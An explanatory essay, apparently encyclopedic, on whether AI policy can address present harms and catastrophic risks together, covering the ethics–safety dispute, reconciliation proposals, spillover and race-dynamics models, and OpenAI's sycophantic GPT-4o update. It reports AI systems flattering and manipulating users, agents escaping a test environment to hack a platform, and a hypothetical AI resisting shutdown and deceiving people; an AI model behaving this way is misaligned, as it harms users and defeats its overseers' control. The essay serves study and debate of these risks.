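# The "address both" reply: whether AI policy can serve present harms and catastrophic risks together

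## The dispute over present and catastrophic AI harms

Artificial intelligence already harms people, and many of those who build it believe it could one day kill very large numbers of people. Researchers, campaigners and politicians disagree about how much attention, money and legislation each concern deserves, and about whether the two compete at all. The dispute began before ChatGPT, but it became public in 2023 and intensified again in September 2026.

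Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, unsafe chatbots, labour abuses and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). In an early case from 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-authored what Fortune (2022) called a landmark study, which found racial and gender bias in facial recognition software. The software worked worse on some people's faces than on others', which matters when police rely on it.

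Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of control. A terrorist group using an AI model to make a biological weapon would be a case of misuse. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential. People on both sides of the dispute often switch between the two terms. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) sets out the usual argument for existential risk from AI, which is that people can build a machine far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless they take great care over the machine's goals, those goals may conflict with human welfare, and the machine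 will put its goals first.

The AI ethics community is made up of researchers and groups concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and present harms. Gebru, one of its best-known members, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her over a paper on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. The paper warned that these models are expensive, harm the environment and tend to promote racism. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI from the standpoint of the people it is most likely to harm.

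The AI safety community consists of researchers and groups whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, for example, leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. (Alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that agree with people's.) In September 2026, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as Phillips reported in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

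These labels are crude. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other", and Häggström retells the joke as exaggerated but uncomfortably close to the truth. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the picture of two camps a caricature, because the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people who agree with parts of each. They also object to the older labels "near-term" and "long-term" for the two sets of concerns, since discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and a loss of control over AI may do serious harm within a decade.

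Still, Bristow and colleagues find real differences behind the caricature, the deepest of which is over probability. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to consider the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already badly off. So two people who agreed on the odds of disaster could still disagree about how to spend the budget.

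### Argument, reply and rejoinder

The distraction argument is that attention to AI catastrophe takes attention or resources from present harms. Regulators, academics and funders have limited time and money, so an official who spends a year on catastrophic risks can't spend that year on biased hiring software. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker adds a moral objection in remarks reproduced in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. Low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people already live with threats from these systems. She says that waiting for a threat that also reaches the rich implies that the harms to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

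The "address both" reply is that the two concerns are compatible, share causes and call for overlapping remedies. In Bristow and colleagues' version, both communities blame competitive pressure and limited accountability, think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policy proposals. If they are right, a law that makes companies answer for their products could help someone denied a loan by an algorithm and also lower the odds of a disaster.

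Critics respond that "both" is rhetoric unless money, staff and access are divided between the two. As Bristow and colleagues summarise the complaint, the safety community has organised better, recruited more students, placed sympathetic people in influential posts and framed prominent government responses in its own terms. Some in the safety community dispute that any such imbalance exists.

Häggström expected to find each community telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Safety researchers almost never complained to him about ethics researchers' work, but they were annoyed at being told to stop talking themselves. He says openly that he sympathizes more with the safety side, and part of his evidence is private conversation. The rejoinder also offers an explanation less flattering to the safety community, which is that it has little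 reason to ask anyone to step back if it really does hold the larger share of money and access.

### The exchange of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter also angered researchers who were themselves working to limit AI's damage to society. As Bristow and colleagues recount, these researchers objected that the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

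A second open letter, one sentence long, followed that spring. Hundreds of researchers, investors and academics signed it, along with the chief executives of the major AI companies. They declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letter did not mention discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, and the chief executives' signatures gave critics another reason to be suspicious.

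Complaints multiplied after the two letters, according to Häggström. The journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Others suggested that people were raising the alarm about extinction in bad faith, to distract from the real issues.

Geoffrey Hinton, who speaks from the safety side and helped pioneer the neural networks on which current AI runs, said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". In the same sentence, he called the prospect that digital intelligence will replace humans as the "apex intelligence" the more serious threat. His answer shows the appeal of "address both", because it agrees with critics that present harms are urgent. It also shows the weakness of that reply, because critics worried about funding for present harms will mainly notice that he ranked them second.

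### The revival in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He accused the AI companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and of "gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

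The warning reached an audience already concerned about advanced AI. OpenAI had recently disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face, and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence.

Four days after Coxon's post, the heads of the largest laboratories joined in. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of their models. One danger he named was that rogue AI agents could take over the whole internet, perhaps within six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him later that day.

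Amodei's plan included some concrete measures. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they could observe its safety practices from within, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also asked for government regulation, common safety standards among the leading laboratories and, hardest of all, an international speed limit on self-improving AI.

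Critics of doom talk answered within days. *Wired* published an interview with Gebru, with a headline quoting her as saying that all of it is "meant to distract us". She developed the point on 1 October in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said company heads market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". In her view, they want to police themselves so that they can escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it.

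David Sacks, a former Trump official who fears that a slowdown would let China catch up, used the same phrase. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei's essay only partly fits the charge, because he also asked for outside evaluators and government rules. The charge better fits the safety standards that President Trump and leading technology executives, including Amodei, later signed at the White House on 29 September. Those standards were voluntary, the journalist Nermeen Shaikh reported in Goodman and Shaikh's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026).

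The columnist Natasha Lennard made that month's fullest case that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, focuses on the effects of such talk and declines to guess whether the executives believe what they say. She calls it a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" and argues that those who profit from the AI boom will probably also profit from investment in AI safety. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was gaining support across party lines.

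The timing is weak evidence of a diversion, since Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face affair explain it at least as well. Berkowitz lends her some support, though, by suggesting that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen.

Richard Seymour makes a bolder version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling investors that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented sums. Scholars call this kind of talk "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's 2021 term for criticism that benefits the companies selling a technology by exaggerating its power.

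The events of that September do not fit the theory well. AI shares fell during the scare, as Lennard concedes, and Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, citing the amount of safety work still to do. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so he would gain nothing from a rise in its share price. Some executives may still exaggerate for gain.

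Leigh Phillips replied to the sceptics in the same magazine a day after Seymour. He concedes that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier prophecies of doom, from overpopulation to the "grey goo" of runaway nanotechnology, came to nothing. But Phillips writes that the moral of the boy who cried wolf was never that wolves do not exist. He argues that a warning can be convenient for the industry and still be true, so one has to look at the evidence.

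Phillips argues that many people who ask for stronger precautions have no stake in the industry. He names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of systemic risk to banking infrastructure, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that moved from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. These examples are a fairly good answer to the charge of self-interest. They give less support to the claim that AI could cause extinction, since a banking collapse is far less severe, and Phillips himself says that one need not find extinction especially plausible to expect grave danger. He also offers the institute's change of course as a sign that serious people take the risk seriously, but those who believe the distraction argument object to exactly this kind of shift from ethical questions to catastrophic ones.

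### What the critics disagree about

Some critics think there is no real catastrophic risk to weigh against present harms. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, repeat the claim in the book *The AI Con* that the evidence for the doom scenarios is thin, "we'd say even nonexistent". Emily Bender, a linguist, helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings word patterns together statistically without understanding their meaning. On that view of the technology, an AI takeover is a fantasy. Whittaker has called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

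Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher, asked in September how AI was supposed to cause a catastrophe, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to brew a virus. Häggström had addressed that question two years earlier, writing that an AI without a body could still act through people by persuading or deceiving them. He also complains that ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk seldom explain where the argument for it goes wrong.

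Other critics accept much of the danger but object to the emphasis on extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that humanity may be gone in five years and says that constant attention to such "end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. But he writes that AI poses many real risks, and he defends Coxon against attacks on his character. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* starts from the premise that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it ends in extinction, and directs its anger at the private companies that hold such power.

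The "address both" reply partly answers critics of this second sort, because a fairer division of money and attention would meet much of their complaint. It does little to answer Bender, because if the danger is imaginary, any money spent on it is wasted, no matter how much funding goes to work on present harms.

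## What the "address both" reply claims and what it needs to be true

The "address both" reply combines five claims. The first is that a person can worry about present harms and catastrophic risks without contradiction. The second is that the two share causes, such as competition between companies and secrecy about how systems work. Defenders also say that present harms can build up into a catastrophe, that the same remedies help against both, and that interest in one need not reduce interest in the other. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and proving one does not prove the rest.

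| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The concerns are compatible | A consistent set of beliefs that includes both | A contradiction between them |
| They share causes | Cases where the same pressure or secrecy led to a present harm and to a dangerous lapse | Present harms that persist where the pressure is absent |
| Present harms can build up | Models or historical cases in which many small harms weaken a society past recovery | Societies that absorb such harms and recover |
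| The same remedies help both | A rule or technique that measurably reduces both | Remedies that do nothing for the other concern, or make it worse |
| Attention can grow | Coverage, bills and donations for present harms that hold steady as talk of catastrophe rises | A fall in them that talk of catastrophe caused |

Compatibility is the easiest of the five to establish and supports the reply least. A city council can believe in both fire prevention and flood defences and still spend nine-tenths of its budget on floods. Many critics of doom talk already accept compatibility. The Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch works mainly on present and near-future problems, but says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously too. It complains that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing.

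That complaint is about how resources are divided, so pointing out that the two concerns are compatible doesn't answer it. A defender of "address both" has to show either that the actual division of money, staff and access is reasonable, or that work on one concern helps the other so much that the division hardly matters.

### Early attempts at a truce

The distraction argument was in print by 2016, when Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that hand-wringing about superintelligence distracted from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The "address both" reply appeared the same year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, said that nobody had to choose between short-term and long-term threats, because some actions address both.

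Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, turned this into a programme. He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they redraw the line between them. The division that mattered, he thought, was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it for society's benefit. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together on three things:

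- **Norms.** They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. If the norm lasts, it will still be there when today's distant systems arrive.
- **Technical research.** Baum's example was a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems. One of its authors was Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who said at the time that the problems in it mattered for near-term and long-term AI alike.
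- **Policy.** Lawyers and officials who learn about AI in order to deal with self-driving cars will be better prepared for whatever comes later.

Baum acknowledged that the truce might fail because futurists who start from an ethical concern for all future people tend to see anything "merely near-term", including racial bias in criminal sentencing, as trivial by comparison. He also advised leading with present harms because they are easier to sell, and expected some of the researchers won over this way to become interested in the long term. This is sensible coalition-building, but critics could fairly object that it treats present harms partly as a way to recruit people for long-term work.

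A year later, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) described what each side could gain from the other. People worried about the long term should care about the short term because policies and collaborations formed now could shape what happens later. People working on immediate problems could use the other side's big-picture forecasting. The exchange is slightly uneven, because present harms matter to the first group's own goal, but forecasts won't fund the second group's work, such as investigating a biased hiring tool.

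In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) thought that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" caused problems because they combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, an algorithm already in use could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting such cases because they belonged to neither camp.

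They also gave an example of people arguing past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that it was no threat to humanity. He was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had never said that it was coming soon. Their real disagreement was over whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

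Clearing up such confusions helps, but it doesn't resolve every disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that the main one left was a tension between working on problems that might be extreme and on problems people already understand. Other disagreements were moral, and close to the differences in values that Bristow and colleagues describe.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed cooperating anyway through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea they borrowed from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement settle on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it, as with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas believed AI policy met both conditions.

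They suggested four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, regulation of military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on hidden tools for steering what citizens see and believe. In the last area, people worried about companies that profit from surveillance could vote for the same privacy law as people worried that a future regime might use AI to make its values permanent.

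Stix and Maas supported their case with history. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas argued, missed a chance to get politicians to engage with responsible development. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the arms control treaty of 1972. Cases like these cannot show that unity causes success, and Stix and Maas presented them only as lessons that might carry over to AI policy.

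Stix and Maas had already raised much of the rejoinder in their list of drawbacks. An agreement without shared reasons may break down when circumstances change, and it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, people may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything. They therefore wanted every agreement tied to a specific policy.

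Their method works better for laws than for budgets. Two legislators can vote for the same bill for opposite reasons, but a funder with a fixed sum has to decide how much to give each concern, and an incompletely theorized agreement doesn't settle that. The funder could split the money evenly without a theory, as people often do when they can't agree, but none of these early proposals called for an even split.

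### Whether present harms can build up into catastrophe

The early proposals mostly treated present harms and catastrophe as separate problems that happened to call for some of the same work. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects them more closely in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe.

On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers resources and resists being switched off because both help it make paperclips, and it wipes out humanity in the process. The harm comes from a single source that reaches into every part of society, and each gain in power makes the next one easier.

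On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. No single AI system has to be especially powerful. Kasirzadeh describes the process in four steps. A disturbance begins, for instance with a faulty model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. Other systems then build on the bad output and make the errors larger. The damage eventually crosses a threshold beyond which a small shock can make the whole system collapse.

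She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Deepfakes have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they are constantly watched. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts crash already unstable markets. Disinformation turns frightened people against each other, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

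If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who cares only about existential risk still has a reason to fight deepfakes and mass surveillance. She concludes that researchers should give "equal attention" to how social harms compound, and calls this a rebalancing of safety research. That conclusion supports the critics who want a different allocation as much as it supports those who say the two concerns belong together.

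The scenario is a thought experiment, though, and parts of it are open to doubt. She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but societies recovered from most of the damage, so it is poor evidence that such damage is permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so complex a process, and replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring. She leaves the simulations and the warning thresholds to future work.

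The scenario's trigger is another weakness, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe by itself. The AI safety community already worries about such attacks, and the scenario also includes engineered pathogens. The earlier harms could plausibly make society less able to cope with a disaster, but it is harder to see how discrimination and surveillance would cause one on their own.

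Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social harm has existential implications. A man wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition suffers a serious injustice even if his arrest never contributes to the fall of civilization. An argument that his case matters only as a step towards extinction would be open to Whittaker's moral objection.

The link may also run in the other direction. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, they could make today's problems much worse long before anyone loses control of them. Fabricated videos would become cheaper and more convincing, surveillance would become more thorough, and employers might replace workers faster than governments could respond. Stix and Maas expected a milder version, in which AI's effects on surveillance, jobs and warfare grow with its capabilities. The possibility of rapid self-improvement gives campaigners against present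 harms a reason to care how fast AI develops, even if they don't believe AI could cause extinction. But this reason won't persuade critics like Bender, who don't believe rapid self-improvement is possible.

### Whether attention to one concern takes from the other

Many defenders of "address both" think that concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms are what economists call complements, meaning that one increases the other, as demand for printers raises demand for ink. The distraction argument assumes they are substitutes, which take each other's place, like butter and margarine. Readers who have just learned that a carmaker hid faulty brakes will probably want more stories about that carmaker, including stories about how it treats its workers. Fear of what AI might do could similarly make people more curious about what it is doing already.

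Money may also be harder to divert than the distraction argument implies. In an early statement for the Future of Life Institute (2018), the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna said there didn't seem to be much of a trade-off in funding or talent, since people who care most about social justice will tend to work on algorithmic bias and those who care most about the distant future will tend to work on superintelligence. Baum similarly thought that, for someone with a long-term outlook, AI competes with nuclear war and global warming rather than with present harms. If a donor would otherwise have given the money to pandemic prevention, a grant for research on AI takeover takes no money from the AI ethics community.

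This is a good argument about private donors with fixed interests, but it is much weaker for a government institute with one budget or a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill. The comparison to the carmaker is also imperfect, because the same reporters could cover both of those stories, while in AI the two concerns are championed by different groups that often distrust each other. When a minister invites one group to advise on extinction, its members also gain influence over the minister's other decisions about AI.

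Krakovna conceded that media attention might be a real trade-off, and suggested that giving present concerns essentially all the airtime could "in theory" resolve it. Five years later, the same institute published the letter calling for a six-month pause, which put catastrophic risk on front pages around the world. AI had advanced a great deal in between, which gave the institute reason to change its approach, but critics can point out that it did not stick to her suggestion.

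The most careful examination of the distraction argument is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025). (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not entirely neutral.) They reconstruct the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

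Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives dominate debates because they were already powerful, and other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that concern about existential risk may even draw attention to other risks. Survey experiments can test whether it does so in individual opinions, but not in how a committee schedules its time.

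Some of these answers are stronger than others. The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it seems, because an executive can play down a product's present harm while emphasizing a remote one. The evidence is also from 2023 and 2024. Swoboda and colleagues found only limited signs that companies consistently framed the discussion around future risks, though they also mention that technology executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

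A larger limitation is that Swoboda and colleagues test whether present harms *lost* attention, while the rejoinder is about shares. Funding for AI ethics could grow every year and still be a tenth of the total. The distraction argument would then fail, but the complaint about allocation would stand. Swoboda and colleagues do allow that there may be "some tradeoffs". For example, cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but look useless to someone worried about extinction.

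### How much the overlap is worth

A hypothetical example shows why the size of the overlap matters. Suppose society has 100 units to spend on the two concerns and gives 90 to catastrophic risk and 10 to present harms. Each unit spent on one concern also gives *k* units of benefit, called spillover, to the other. Present harms then receive 10 + 90*k* units of benefit, compared with 50 + 50*k* under an even split.

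| Spillover (*k*) | Present harms under a 90/10 split | Present harms under an even split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 60 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 90 | 8 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The difference is 40(1 − *k*). If spillover is low, present harms get less than half of what they would under an even split. If spillover is high, the critics are still right that present harms get less, but the difference hardly matters. At a *k* of about 0.44, present harms do as well under the 90/10 split as they would under an even split with no spillover.

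Spillover need not be equal in both directions. Suppose that work on present harms passes on 0.8 of its benefit, perhaps because it builds regulators and habits of inspection useful against any danger, while work on catastrophic risk passes on only 0.2. Moving from a 90/10 split in favor of catastrophic risk to an even split then raises the benefit on present harms from 28 to 60 and lowers the benefit on catastrophic risk only from 98 to 90. Someone who cared about both would have a strong reason to move the money. If the two spillover values were reversed, the case for moving it would be much weaker.

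The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the hundredth unit does as much good as the first, but a neglected field probably gains more from each extra researcher than a crowded one. It also gives all work on a concern the same *k*, although *k* varies from project to project. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, probably has a high *k*. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that watching a system's behaviour may not be enough to catch either deception or some kinds of discrimination, because both depend on how the system reaches its answers. A test of whether an AI system can help design a pathogen probably has a low *k*, because it does very little for someone whom an algorithm has refused a loan.

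Kasirzadeh gives another reason not to assume that *k* is high. She thinks the two routes to catastrophe need different kinds of governance. Preventing sudden takeover requires central control of advanced AI, much like the nuclear non-proliferation regime, while preventing slow accumulation requires many separate bodies that monitor their own sectors and share what they find. She thinks governments can combine the two, but they would still have to fund both.

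Funders can increase the overlap by choosing projects that serve both concerns. So a funder that tells critics the overlap is large should be able to name such projects among its grants.

### Agreement in words only

Critics suspect that people say "both" and then carry on as before. Harding and Kirk-Giannini put this in terms of a distinction philosophers make between the concept people think they are using and the one that guides what they do. Many AI safety researchers would agree that their field exists to prevent harm from AI, which would include bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, researchers and organisations often treat those subjects as marginal and reserve "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems. They want the field to live up to its broad definition and political discussions of AI safety to include experts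 on social harms.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sort the ways the two communities deal with each other into four modes. In "radical confrontation", each side tries to discredit the other, for instance by accusing the founders of AI safety of bad intentions or by dismissing AI ethics as non-technical. "Disengagement" means refusing to discuss the dispute, often by calling for everyone to get on with the technical work.

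The "compartmentalized coexistence" mode closely matches the critics' complaint. The communities share conferences and committees but talk past each other, and each acknowledges the other "only rhetorically". One group may take fairness and the other alignment, without either asking how their work fits together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that this can keep a coalition going, but warn that people may use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods, priorities or commitments.

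That warning suggests a test for anyone who says "both": ask what they now do differently. The test would be unfair to some individuals, since a researcher who spends her whole career on alignment can sincerely support work on bias, just as a heart surgeon can support cancer research. It makes more sense for foundations, government institutes and summit organisers, because they decide how much of each kind of work gets done and who takes part.

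Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the fourth mode, "critical bridging", in which the two sides state their disagreements and still produce something together, such as a joint evaluation or a shared proposal for a standard. They concentrate on research problems that both communities already study, and their survey of 3,550 papers found several, including transparency. They leave aside the harder task of reconciling the communities or their moral outlooks. Yet they also describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention, and two teams can write a paper on transparency together while their budgets remain very different.

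## Competition between developers as a shared cause

The AI ethics and AI safety communities both blame competition between companies. If they are right, the same pressure could help cause both a chatbot that harms a teenager today and a far more dangerous system that escapes control later. Researchers call this pressure "race dynamics", meaning that competition pushes developers to release sooner and spend less on precaution than they otherwise would.

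### How a race lowers precaution

A company that releases a model first can win users, press coverage and investors before its rivals release theirs. Testing delays the release and uses staff and computing power that the company could put into its next model. If a poorly tested model goes wrong, much of the damage falls on users and on people who never chose to use it.

Suppose an extra month of testing a company's product would prevent $50 million of harm to the public, and courts would make the company pay for half of any harm it caused. With no rival, a month's delay costs the company $10 million in sales. It runs the tests, because skipping them would cost it $25 million in damages. But suppose a rival is about to launch a similar product, and customers who try the rival's product first will probably stay with it. The delay now costs $30 million, so the company skips the tests.

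If courts made the company pay only a tenth of the harm, or $5 million, it would skip the tests even without a rival. A monopolist has little reason to be careful when other people bear nearly all of the damage it does, so competition affects how careful a company is only when the company bears a fair share of that damage.

A catastrophe would hit the developers too, which ought to make them careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed why that incentive might not be enough. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability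 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team (Δ) and on enmity:

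*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make overtaking worth about 0.2 to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability 0.4, and the second team values that success at 0.5. Staying behind is therefore also worth 0.2, so the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking.

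But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a safety of almost 0.3. Overtaking would be worth about 0.3 to the second team, against 0.25 for staying behind. So the leader can't be more careful without risking its lead, even though it would also suffer from the disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
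|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Extra teams usually make things worse. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Knowledge can also increase the danger. If the two teams could see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from a half to two-thirds, because a leader who sees a rival close behind reduces its safety. This result concerns what rivals know about each other's capabilities, so it is not a reason to avoid telling the public how a company tests its models.

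The model makes strong assumptions. One team wins the only prize, all teams feel the same enmity, and each unit of precaution reduces capability by exactly one unit. Nobody regulates the teams, and the model omits losses to outsiders. Real chatbot companies sell to the same customers year after year, and a scandal can drive those customers away. The model shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster could still cause one, but not how likely that is. It also has little direct bearing on present harms, most of which fall on the outsiders it omits.

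### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The sycophantic version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update made its model flatter users. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding good answers, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

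Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the small group of users who tried it approved. OpenAI later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The episode is weak evidence for race dynamics. OpenAI's account of it doesn't mention rivals. A company competing for users has a reason to prize their approval, but so does a monopolist that earns more when people spend longer on its product. Lack of time also doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since OpenAI had the testers' warnings and chose to trust the numbers instead.

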